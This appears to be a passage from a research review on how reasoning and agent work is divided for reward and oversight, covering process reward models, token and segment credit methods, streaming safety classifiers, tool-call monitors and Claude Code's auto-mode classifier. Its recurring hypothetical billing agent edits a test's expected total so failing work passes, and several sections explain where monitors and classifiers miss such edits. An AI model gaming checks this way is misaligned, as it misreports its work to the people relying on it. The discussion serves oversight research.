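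They attribute the result to credit assignment. On hard problems nearly every attempt contains an error somewhere, so a model learns little from being told that another attempt failed and much more from being told where. They also argue, citing Stuhlmüller and Byun, that step supervision is safer because it rewards the reasoning directly. Safer methods often reduce performance somewhat, but this one improved it, at least in mathematics.

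The study did not use any of these reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. It is evidence that step labels produce better rankers, but it doesn't settle whether step rewards work in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also rated PRMs highly for ranking.

### Results since 2023

PRM800K has remained a good source of labels. Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on several kinds of data. They tested the models on finding the first wrong step in a solution, using ProcessBench, and on choosing among eight solutions to problems from seven collections, mostly mathematics.

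| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Correct choice among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Automatic estimates of later success | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| No PRM, majority vote | | | 66.2% |

The process reward model (PRM) trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even on problems harder than those the annotators had seen, and it used less than a third as much data as the others. But the ranking reversed when the PRMs had to choose answers, and none of the three beat a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues blame the second test, because the model that wrote the solutions sometimes reached right answers through flawed steps, and a PRM that correctly rejects such a solution gets a lower score.

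That explanation fits the case for judging steps, although the differences in the last column are small. The PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* clearly beat majority voting, but it was a much larger model and had up to 1,860 solutions to choose from. A step judge may therefore help little when there are few candidates, and a developer who wants only the right answer might do as well with a majority vote.

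### What counts as a step

All of these results depend on how researchers decide where steps begin and end. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) defines a step as the smallest unit of reasoning, such as a single calculation or deduction. In practice, most researchers split the text at blank lines. *TRACES* (2026), which reviews the methods in use, finds no agreement on a definition.

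*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have done little to validate splitting reasoning at line breaks, and cites PRM800K as support. But Lightman and colleagues trained the model behind PRM800K to write one step per line, so the line breaks in that dataset fall between steps. Models without that training may put line breaks anywhere. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that the method becomes less reliable when a model uses single line breaks or few line breaks. A language model can mark the steps instead, but it may divide the same text differently each time or alter the wording.

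Splitting at blank lines is still better than splitting arbitrarily. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) classified the kinds of thinking in reasoning models' output and found that 82.2% of paragraphs contained exactly one kind. In a sample of 100 reasoning records, splitting by sentence instead raised the share from 73.2% to 89.0% but produced 1.63 times as many pieces to label. A paragraph with one kind of thinking can still contain several claims, some right and some wrong.

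Length limits are a cruder solution. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), which detects when a model has begun to repeat itself, merges paragraphs, aiming for pieces of 200 to 1,000 characters, because very short pieces are often too noisy. Step size also directly affects a score calculated by multiplying the step probabilities. If a PRM gives every step of the billing agent's reasoning a 99% chance of being correct, the product is 37% for 100 lines and 5% for the same text cut into 300 sentences. A perfectly calibrated PRM would compensate by scoring shorter steps higher, but Lightman and colleagues noticed a slight bias against solutions with more steps.

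Merging steps reduces the noise but creates a labelling problem. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, merge neighbouring steps, give each merged step the label of its last original step, and train on both the merged and the original versions. With pairs of steps, average accuracy in choosing solutions rose by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. With groups of four, one of the three training methods did worse on one test than it did without merging. If a group covers the entire solution, its label becomes an outcome label.

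*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) groups at most two steps together because it's hard to write consistent labeling rules for larger groups. If each step can be positive, neutral or negative, two steps have 9 possible combinations and four have 81. A group with one positive, one neutral and two negative steps, for example, has no obvious label.

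A neater solution is to judge the steps first and merge them afterwards. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) joins consecutive steps that received the same verdict into one "thought" and gives each thought a single reward. In the billing argument, steps 1 and 2 would form one thought and steps 3 and 4 another. Splitting a correct passage into ten sentences would then bring no extra reward, provided the judge approved all ten. But the judge still has to assess each step, so any noise in those verdicts remains.

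Code is harder to divide than mathematics because its parts are nested and depend on one another. Zheng and colleagues point out that judging every line adds noise and breaks up syntactic units, while judging whole functions loses some of the detail that PRMs are meant to provide. A PRM may penalise valid code just because it was split in an awkward place. In the billing repair, a line that charges the new plan's full price could look wrong until the next line subtracts the unused half.

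The survey by Zheng and colleagues proposes that models learn to mark the boundaries between steps themselves, perhaps with a special token. Yang and colleagues tried something similar. They had language models divide about 2,000 solutions by meaning, then trained the model that writes solutions to produce its own separators. The survey also suggests PRMs that work at several scales, with small rewards for correct syntax in a token or line and larger ones for the logic of a block. Its most radical suggestion is to drop steps altogether and have a separate critic that would monitor the model's internal states continuously and intervene only when the reasoning goes wrong.

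## The case for scoring tokens and computed segments

One reasoning step can contain several decisions, of which only one is wrong. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small model working out how much a woman will earn by selling 24 maples at $300 each and 600 pines at $200 each. The model writes that the maples will bring in 600 × $300. A step label would mark the whole line as wrong, although the rest of the setup is right and the step might have been correct if the model had started the number with a 2. The model was unsure at exactly that point, giving the digit 6 a probability below 0.9.

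Steps also tend to end where the model has little to decide. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that models are particularly confident at line breaks and less sure inside mathematical expressions, when choosing nouns and when settling on a final answer. *GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem with agents' turns. In a single turn, an agent may choose a tool, write its arguments and interpret a result, and only one of these may be harmful.

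### Token rewards from outcome labels

Nobody could label the billing agent's 12,000 tokens by hand, and it is hard to say what a correct "the" would even be. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get a score for every token from outcome labels alone. They take two copies of a language model and keep one fixed as a reference. They train the other so that the following score is high for solutions with correct answers and low for the rest:

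r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here y is the whole solution, π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained copy and the reference give it, and β is a scaling constant, usually 0.05 in their experiments. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

r(yₜ) = β log [π(yₜ | earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier tokens)]

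This term is the token's reward. If the reference gives the billing agent's "60" a probability of 0.40 and the trained copy gives it 0.10, the reward is 0.05 × ln 0.25, or about −0.069. A token whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60 gets about +0.009. The token rewards add up to the episode's score.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of token rewards up to any point is a kind of average of the final score over all the ways the reference model might continue from there. The running total is therefore a forecast of the final score, and each token's reward is the change in that forecast.

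But the forecast predicts the trained model's own score, which may be wrong. The proof follows from how the score is defined, so it holds for any pair of language models, even if the second copy learned nothing useful in training. It guarantees that the token rewards agree with the episode's score, but not that they fall on the tokens that caused the failure. If a failed solution should score −0.5, a model could assign the full −0.5 to one token or −0.001 to each of 500 tokens, and both would fit the label equally well.

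In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object that training methods that add or average step scores give every step equal credit, whichever one was responsible for the result. Comparing many solutions should correct some of this, since a mistake that appears mostly in failed solutions will lose probability more often than a phrase that appears in all of them. But a harmless word that often accompanies mistakes will also lose probability.

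The experiments don't settle the matter, because they tested how well reward models choose between whole solutions. Three models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each competition problem, and a reward model picked one. The three models averaged 39.1% without any selection. The best token-reward model raised this to 50.4%, while a PRM trained on automatic step labels reached 47.8%. Another version of the token-reward model scored 48.4% and took about 1/39 as much computing power to develop as that PRM. But an ordinary chat model with no reward training reached 45.8% by ranking solutions with its own probabilities, so more than half of the improvement was available without learning from the outcome labels. Zhang and colleagues also tested open PRMs on solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. All but their own two models detected fewer than half of these.

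*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the token rewards for reinforcement learning, in a method called PRIME. Each token's advantage has two parts. One compares the episode's outcome with the outcomes of other attempts at the same task. The other adds up the token rewards from that token to the end of the episode, also relative to the other attempts. PRIME uses the outcome labels from each new batch of attempts to update both the reward model and the policy.

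PRIME addresses two of DeepSeek's objections to process rewards, since nobody has to define a step and updating the reward model needs no extra labels. The updates were essential, because a fixed reward model became steadily worse at distinguishing correct attempts from incorrect ones, while one that kept learning improved. PRIME needed only 40% as many steps as outcome-only training to reach the same training reward. After 240 steps, it averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding tests, compared with 36.9% for outcome-only training. Token rewards can evidently speed up training, although nobody has shown that they identify the tokens where mistakes occur.

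### Why single tokens are noisy

Most tokens don't change an episode's chance of success. Suppose a model that predicts success is usually off by about 0.05. When the agent writes "the", the true chance stays the same, so any change in the prediction is error. A 50-token passage containing a bad decision might lower the true chance by 0.4, and an error of 0.05 hardly matters against a drop that large.

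*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) blames this problem for PPO's difficulties with long reasoning, because PPO normally combines predictions made at every token. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) likewise argues that token-level rewards add noise and destabilise multi-turn agent training.

Token scores can also miss most of a mistake. Li and colleagues compared a model with a copy of itself that was given the reference solution. The two differed most at words such as "So", "But" and "Therefore", where the reasoning takes a direction. They often matched again afterwards, because even in a bad direction, each word follows naturally from the ones before it. Scoring each token separately would therefore penalise the "So" and miss much of the bad reasoning after it, whereas a segment can cover both.

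### Segment Policy Optimization

The method of Guo and colleagues, Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), measures progress by having the model finish the solution from several points. For short solutions it works as follows:

1. Mark each token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9. These cutpoints are places where the solution could have gone another way. Each segment contains five of them.
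2. At each boundary between segments, have the model finish the solution nine times, and record the share of correct results.
3. Subtract the share at the start of a segment from the share at its end. The difference is the segment's advantage.
4. Apply this advantage only to the cutpoints in the segment, since the model was nearly certain of the other tokens.

Suppose the billing agent's work has three segments, with ten continuations from each boundary, and the repair then fails the original test:

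| Segment | Success before | Success after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces the overcharge to the code for changing plans | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Decides that customers owe the new plan's full price | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Writes the repair | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The advantages add up to −0.5, the drop from the initial estimate to the actual result, because the intermediate estimates cancel out. GRPO would give all three segments the same negative advantage, including the one that helped. But with only ten continuations, chance typically shifts the difference between two estimates by about 0.2, so the +0.1 could easily be noise, while the −0.4 is more likely to be real. Guo and colleagues found that four or nine continuations were enough for training, presumably because such errors average out over many episodes.

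Assigning credit more finely makes a bad check more dangerous. If the developer ran the tests as the agent left them, changing the expected total to $60 might raise the chance of success from 0.2 to nearly 1. The edit would then earn about +0.8, by far the largest reward in the episode.

On grade-school mathematics, SPO beat PPO and GRPO by 6 to 12 percentage points with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The researchers also tested the fourth step separately, by limiting GRPO's updates to uncertain tokens and by removing that limit from SPO:

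| Advantage | Update all tokens | Update only uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One per episode (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| One per segment (SPO) | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Scoring segments added only 3.1 points with the limit in place, compared with 9.3 without it. A single verdict per episode could therefore provide much of the benefit, as long as training concentrated on the tokens where the model had a real choice.

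Segments with two cutpoints did slightly better than segments with five, and segments with 100 did much worse. Guo and colleagues conclude that scoring single tokens would add little benefit. Cutting at uncertain tokens also beat cutting at line breaks or at equal lengths, even though it used the fewest continuations.

Sampling separate continuations at every boundary takes too much compute when solutions are long, so SPO builds a tree instead. The model writes six openings, six continuations of each opening, and six endings for each continuation, which gives 216 attempts that share their early parts. On 500 competition problems, this version scored 73.6% to GRPO's 62.0% when solutions were limited to about 2,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%. SPO apparently did more to help the model reach answers sooner than to help it solve additional problems.

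### Four other ways to cut

AdaptiveStep uses segments to build a PRM. Three methods from 2026 use them directly in reinforcement learning: SAE (Gong and colleagues), GEAR (Li and colleagues) and *GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues). Two of the rules for cutting segments use entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Method | Where it cuts | How it scores a segment | Main result |
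|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep | At the 2% of tokens with the lowest probability | 1 if any of eight continuations succeeds, otherwise 0 | Over 30% lower construction cost than earlier open PRMs |
| SAE | At tokens with a probability below 0.2 | Predictions of success, combined only at boundaries | Average of 40.98% on four mathematics tests; best alternative 38.89% |
| GRPO-VPS | So that each segment has a similar number of high-entropy tokens | Change in the model's probability of the correct answer | Up to 2.6 points above GRPO, with reasoning up to 13.7% shorter |
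| GEAR | Starts where the model departs from a copy that sees the solution; ends when entropy rises | Size of the departure at the start | 53.7% on a test of multiple tool calls; GRPO 38.3% |

AdaptiveStep's rule cuts at 2% of tokens, so it would cut the billing agent's 12,000 tokens about 240 times. Liu and colleagues took the 2% from a claim about how much of human thinking is deep, which is a weak reason to use it for language models. Their labels are also lenient, because a segment passes if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. If a bad decision leaves a 30% chance of success, the segment will still pass 94% of the time. Their better PRM came first in three of four comparisons at choosing among solutions. They attribute its weaker result in the fourth to the rival PRMs having been trained on test problems from the same source.

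SAE keeps PPO's model for predicting success but relies on fewer of its predictions. It beat the alternatives at every probability threshold from 0.05 to 0.9, so its results did not depend on a finely tuned cutoff. Gong and colleagues also prove that longer segments lower an upper limit on the error from bad predictions. The proof assumes segments of equal length, but such segments did not make training more efficient in their preliminary experiments. This suggests that where the boundaries fall matters, as well as how many there are.

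GRPO-VPS scores segments without sampling. At each boundary, it appends the known correct answer to the reasoning so far and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer. If the probability of "$45" falls from 0.5 to 0.1 during a segment of the billing argument, that segment scores −0.4. This takes little compute, but it requires a known answer and would reward a lucky guess as readily as a sound deduction. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it improved on GRPO by only 1.1 points, and an ordinary PRM did almost as well, with 52.0% against 52.3%.

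GEAR multiplies an episode's advantage by a number between 0.9 and 1.1, so its adjustments are small. It reduces the credit for suspect segments in successful episodes and increases the blame for them in failed ones, but it never turns credit into blame. If an episode with an advantage of +1.73 passes only because the agent edited a test, the edit still receives at least +1.56.

Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GEAR scored 73.9% on one mathematics test, compared with 67.6% with GRPO. Scoring tokens separately gave 68.3%, and cutting at tool calls gave 68.2%. This counts against using tool calls as the training unit, at least for solving mathematics problems with a Python tool. But raising GEAR's threshold for starting a segment from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced its score to 69.3%, removing most of the gain. GEAR's advantage over cutting at tool calls may therefore depend on careful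 tuning.

A more basic weakness of cutting where a model is uncertain is that models can be confidently wrong. If the billing agent is 95% sure that the expected total should be "60", SPO will not treat that token as a cutpoint or update it directly, and the penalty will fall on uncertain tokens nearby.

### Scoring text as it appears

A classifier that scores each token can interrupt a reply before the model finishes it. Alibaba's Qwen team designed the stream version of its safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to do this. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which guard against misuse such as requests for help with chemical weapons, also score the model's output as it appears. Another option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A probe can be as simple as a weighted sum of activity that the model has to compute anyway.

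Token classifiers and probes produce thousands of scores, which the operator has to combine into one alarm. How the operator combines them affects what the alarm catches and when it goes off. In the invented examples below, a higher score means more suspicion, and all tokens score 0.02 unless the table gives another score.

| Reply | Maximum | Average | Highest average over 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
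| Harmless, 1,000 tokens, with one stray score of 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.021 | 0.067 |
| 1,000 tokens, with a harmful passage of 20 tokens at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.038 | 0.90 |
| 12,000 tokens, with the same harmful passage | 0.90 | 0.021 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 tokens, with one token in every 20 at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Using the maximum score gives the earliest warning, but a single stray score can trigger a false one. This is more likely in long replies because they have more scores, just as it is in long episodes when a monitor scores every tool call.

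Averaging over the whole reply smooths out stray scores but dilutes short harmful passages. In the table, the 12,000-token reply with the harmful passage has about the same average as the harmless reply. This average is also available only when the reply ends. An operator can use a running average instead, but a stray score near the beginning then has a large effect.

A moving window detects the harmful passage well at either length, though with a slight delay. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm would go off at the eleventh token of the passage. The window also misses suspicious tokens scattered thinly through a reply, as in the last row, where the whole-reply average gives a clearer signal.

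How scores are combined also matters during training if each label covers a whole reply. Jia and colleagues used outcome labels alone to train a PRM that estimates, after each step, the probability that the solution so far contains an error. When they trained it on the maximum of these estimates, it soon learned to give a meaningful estimate only after the last step, when it could see the whole solution. A live classifier with the same fault could judge every reply correctly but too late to stop any of them.

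Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which higher estimates count for more. Each estimate pₜ gets a weight proportional to exp(pₜ/α), so the result is close to the maximum when α is small and close to the plain average when α is large. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α is 0.2, the result is 0.87, compared with a maximum of 0.9 and a plain average of 0.37. The resulting PRMs were better at finding errors than others trained on outcomes alone. The method was tested only on mathematics, so its value for live alarms is still unknown.

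A classifier that looks for harmful text could still miss the billing agent's edit, no matter how it combined the scores, because none of the edit's tokens looks wrong on its own.

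## The case for tool calls and subgoals

The main reason to divide an agent's work at tool calls is that the agent affects the world outside its own text only through them. The billing agent's edit, for example, is harmless text until tool call 17, when the surrounding software writes "60" into the test file.

The software that runs tool calls already marks where each one begins and ends. It also records the results, so a judge can compare a call with its result instead of trusting the agent's description. It can also hold a call until a judge approves it. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) argue in *Knowing When to Ask* that tool calls also help with training because each call visibly changes the text the agent is working from, whereas pure reasoning has no such natural breaks.

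### Stopping a call before it runs

Security engineers have long used reference monitors, which are programs that check every request before a system acts on it. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe how one works for an agent. The monitor keeps a state s, a record of the facts its rules depend on. A function Δ predicts how a call t would change that state, and a policy Π allows or blocks the result. Suppose the policy forbids changing a test's expected result unless the user asked for the change. At tool call 17, the monitor would then go through three stages:

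1. **Intercept.** The agent requests the edit, and the monitor holds it before anything reaches the file. The state s₁₇ shows a request to repair billing code and no changes to tests.
2. **Evaluate.** The monitor predicts the next state, s′₁₈ = Δ(s₁₇, t₁₇), in which an expected total has changed without a request. The policy gives Π(s′₁₈) = Block.
3. **Commit or discard.** The monitor discards the prediction, leaves the file alone and tells the agent what went wrong. If the policy had allowed the edit, the software would have run it and s′₁₈ would have become the current state.

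If a check flags the edit made in call 17, the agent can use call 18 to look at the code again. An audit after call 40 would find the same edit, but by then the agent would have made 23 more calls that build on it.

This protection depends on how well the policy is written. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of a rule against sending confidential information to outside services, but that rule would allow the test edit. To stop it, someone has to anticipate test edits and write a rule that blocks them except when prices really have changed.

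The main weakness of judging tool calls is that each one can be harmless by itself, as in the billing repair. A monitor can partly compensate by carrying information from one call to the next. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a classifier gives one user message a 45% chance of containing confidential material and another a 25% chance. The agent then tries to send an outside service a request based on both. A 50% threshold applied to each message separately would clear both. But the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. The researchers' monitor calculates an upper limit like this and blocks the call if the limit is too high. It still evaluates a single call, but it takes into account everything that fed into that call. This helps only with risks that the monitor tracks between calls, and the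 example doesn't show whether live monitors catch other gradual harm in time.

### The gate in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode shows how such a gate works in a widely used product. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions of its coding agent. Anthropic gives a fixed order of checks, in which the first match decides:

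1. The user's own rules can allow an action, refuse it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. The agent may read files and edit those in its working directory, apart from some protected locations.
3. A classifier judges everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and can try another route. Recent versions usually send a fixed notice instead of a written explanation, so the agent learns less from a refusal than it once did.

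The classifier Anthropic described in March 2026 has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged and makes the final decision.

| | Harmless real calls blocked (10,000 calls) | Real overreaching actions missed (52 actions) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
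| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% amounts to about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the tool call as dangerous but wrongly treated the earlier conversation as the user's consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history.

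People may do much worse at this unit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused an agent's requests. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They might have been more careful with their own projects, and Anthropic makes auto mode. But the decline within sessions is a serious problem for any plan to have a person approve 40 calls per repair.

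Giving the classifier more context improved it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the setting, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The unit of oversight stayed the same, and Anthropic mostly changed what information the classifier could see.

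Tool call 17 would still pass the second check because it is an edit inside the project. Anthropic has added a default rule against disabling tests, but it covers only tests that guard security, such as those for access control, and would not cover a test of an invoice total.

### Credit at tool-call boundaries

Tool calls can also mark where training credit changes. CARL, a method from Kumar and colleagues, divides each call into two segments, one for writing the query and one for reading its result. The final answer is another segment, so an episode with K calls has 2K + 1 segments. The billing repair, with 40 calls, has 81. Dividing calls this way partly answers the objection behind GEAR, that a single turn can contain several decisions of different quality.

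A second component, the critic, estimates the chance V of a correct final answer at each boundary. It learns only from whether past attempts succeeded. As in Segment Policy Optimization, a segment's advantage is the change in the estimate from its start to its end. For the last segment, the actual result R, which is 1 or 0, replaces the estimate after it. Suppose an agent looks up when a customer changed plans and eventually gives the right invoice total:

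| Segment | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a query that finds the date | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Misreads the date | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gives the right total | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 |

The query and the misreading receive credit of opposite signs, even though both led to the same successful outcome. However, the method does not distinguish an agent that noticed its mistake from one that was lucky, so the answer in the last row earns +0.7 in either case.

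Kumar and colleagues compared CARL with two versions of Search-R1, an existing method for training models to use search. The results below are for models with 7 billion parameters. Needless tool use means using a tool on a question the untrained model could sometimes answer without one.

| Method | What each advantage covers | Average on three search tests | Needless tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with GRPO | The episode | 31.5% | 87.5% |
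| Search-R1 with PPO | A token | 35.5% | 82.6% |
| CARL | A segment | 42.2% | 38.6% |

CARL was also more accurate than the PPO version on questions that needed no tool (87.0% vs. 77.2%). When the model can answer correctly without a tool, a query adds little to the chance of success, so training gives the query little credit.

The researchers warn that these comparisons do not isolate the effect of credit assignment, because CARL also replaces each tool's raw output with the agent's own summary. A cleaner test varied only λ, the PPO parameter that DeepSeek had also adjusted. With λ at 0, each segment's credit is the change in V across it. With λ at 1, it is R − V(before the segment), which can't be negative in a successful episode or positive in a failed one, so opposite credit is impossible. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0% on five tests with λ at 0 and 40.9% with λ at 1.

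DeepSeek's PPO training, by contrast, improved when it relied less on predictions made partway through. A likely reason for the difference is that DeepSeek's second model had to make a prediction at every token, while CARL's critic makes only a few, usually just after new information arrives. Kumar and colleagues also trained the critic carefully before using it. On one search test, CARL's lead over PPO shrank from 5.1 points to 1.7 when both methods skipped this step.

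Even the prepared critic makes many mistakes. When the agent lost an answer that its search had found, the critic's estimate fell only 72.1% of the time. Finer credit also can't make up for poor tools. On the hardest search test, a better search engine raised CARL's score from 30.4% to 45.0%, a larger gain than CARL's 8.3-point lead over PPO.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE* (short for Turn-level Reward Assignment via Credit Estimation), do without a trained critic. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model calculates how probable the known correct answer is, given everything the agent has gathered so far. This resembles GRPO-VPS, but with the boundaries at tool calls. The remaining gap dₖ is the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant, and the next call's credit is

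δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

Because the credit uses a ratio, progress near the answer counts for more. Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. The sum of these credits depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't raise it by padding the episode with redundant calls.

A search may return only a list of links, and the useful evidence appears when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call some credit for progress made over the next few calls, though this loses the exact protection against padding. They also add the usual GRPO advantage for the final result. On a test of difficult searches, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 7.2% to 35.6% and a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4% to 42.6%. These gains are over the untrained models, so they don't show how much crediting individual calls added to ordinary outcome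 training.

The method suits questions with a short known answer. A programmer could write the billing repair correctly in many ways, so the probability of one particular version would be a poor measure of progress.

### Subgoals and milestone rewards

The person who requested the billing repair may not understand a shell command at call 23, but can probably judge whether the agent has found the cause of the error. Five such judgments would cover the repair. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is some indirect support for asking people about larger units. The difference doesn't prove that they judge plans better, since most single requests are harmless and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

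Subgoals can also reveal a lack of progress that no single call shows. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding et al., 2026) analysed failures of web agents built on three models. About 42% to 49% of the failures came from getting stuck partway, often by repeating the same few actions, even though each action might have been reasonable the first time.

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built a training method called MiRA around milestones:

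1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, reads the task and the current web page and writes a list of subgoals.
2. A checker, also based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, records when an attempt meets each subgoal.
3. The method turns these points into a progress score from 0 to 1, rising evenly between subgoals. If the billing agent met the first of its five subgoals at call 4 and the second at call 12, its progress would be 0.2 at call 4, 0.3 at call 8 and 0.4 at call 12.
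4. A separate model P learns to predict this score from the agent's history.
5. During reinforcement learning, each action earns the ordinary reward r plus a share α of the predicted progress: r′ = r + α[P(after) − P(before)].

An action that undoes progress loses about as much credit as the agent got for making that progress, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. Another model still predicts final success, so the evaluation also takes the true result into account.

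Wang and colleagues tested MiRA on 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with MiRA completed 43.0% of the tasks, compared with 35.1% for WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, and 30.9% for training on worked examples alone. The lead over WebRL is 13 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the subgoals, completed only 23.0% of the tasks itself, so a model can write useful subgoals for tasks it usually fails to finish.

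The main weakness of subgoals is that someone has to define them, and a good attempt may not follow them. When Wang and colleagues checked Gemini's subgoals against the final results, 79% of the attempts that met every subgoal succeeded. But 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one subgoal because they found another way to do the task. Requiring every subgoal would therefore reject many successful attempts. The share of subgoals met was a better guide, and MiRA uses it only as a supplementary reward.

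The wording of a subgoal can also cause trouble. In the billing repair, the agent meets the sensible-sounding subgoal "Runs the full test suite with no failures" by editing the test. "Passes the original tests" would have caught the problem, but someone would have had to anticipate the edit.

*MileGPO* (2026) looks for milestones in the agent's own attempts, so no one has to write subgoals. It treats situations that recur in successful attempts as candidate milestones and those that recur in failed attempts as possible traps. Recurrence alone can produce noisy credit, because not every situation that recurs in successful attempts contributes to success. In the eight attempts at the billing repair, for example, the agent reads the log in both successes and all six failures. The method therefore also weights milestones by how reliable they are and compares different actions taken from the same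 situation.

### Supervising only the steps that matter

Another way to reduce the number of verdicts is to find the few points that decide an episode's outcome. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, look for the key failure step, which they define as the first critical error that the agent never corrects and that is associated with the final failure. They label everything before that step as on track and everything from it onward as heading towards failure. If an agent misread the cause of the billing error at call 12, calls 1 to 11 would still be labelled on track, because a successful attempt might begin the same way.

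A language model finds the key step after the episode ends. It lists possible errors and notes whether the agent corrected each one, then picks the earliest that qualifies. In a check against human labels on 150 episodes, 80.0% of its choices were within one step of the human choice.

Pan and colleagues used the labels to train a simple live monitor on 2,183 episodes. It counts signs of trouble, such as loops and failed actions, and checks whether the agent gives consistent answers when asked several times what it intends to do. In 65% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the agent and the test, the monitor gave a higher risk score to a moment when an agent was heading for failure than to one when it was on track. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time. The monitor could help an operator stop some hopeless attempts early, but at the lower end of this range it would often be wrong.

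The definition also depends on knowing that the episode failed. If the altered test is the final check, the billing repair counts as a success and has no key failure step.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) start from what the user needs to know. Their monitor should report only consequential decisions, including choices that may be reasonable but that the user would want to check, and give the evidence for each. For the billing repair, it might report that the agent had decided to charge the full price of the new plan, and show the code and the changed test. The company could then decide whether that charge was right without reading any of the other calls.

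Part of their benchmark closely resembles the billing repair. The researchers made five changes to each software project. Each change broke a documented behaviour but left all the existing tests passing, and a monitor had to find the changes. Another part uses 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to identify that decision from the record before the objection.

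Sun and colleagues also built a tool that groups related evidence from the code or the agent's record before a monitor reads it. The tool improved most results across eight models. In the sessions with real users, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for finding evidence from 0.533 to 0.585 on one measure and from 0.55 to 0.61 on another. No model scored above 0.61 on any measure in those sessions, so a user who checked only the decisions a monitor reported would still miss many that mattered.

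## Whether finer labels repay their cost

A finer label is worth buying if it improves a model more than spending the same money on extra episodes would. When a program can check the result, as the test suite does for the billing repair, an outcome label costs almost nothing and every step label is an added expense. When a person has to judge the result, also marking the first error adds little work, as Lightman and colleagues argued.

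### The price of a label

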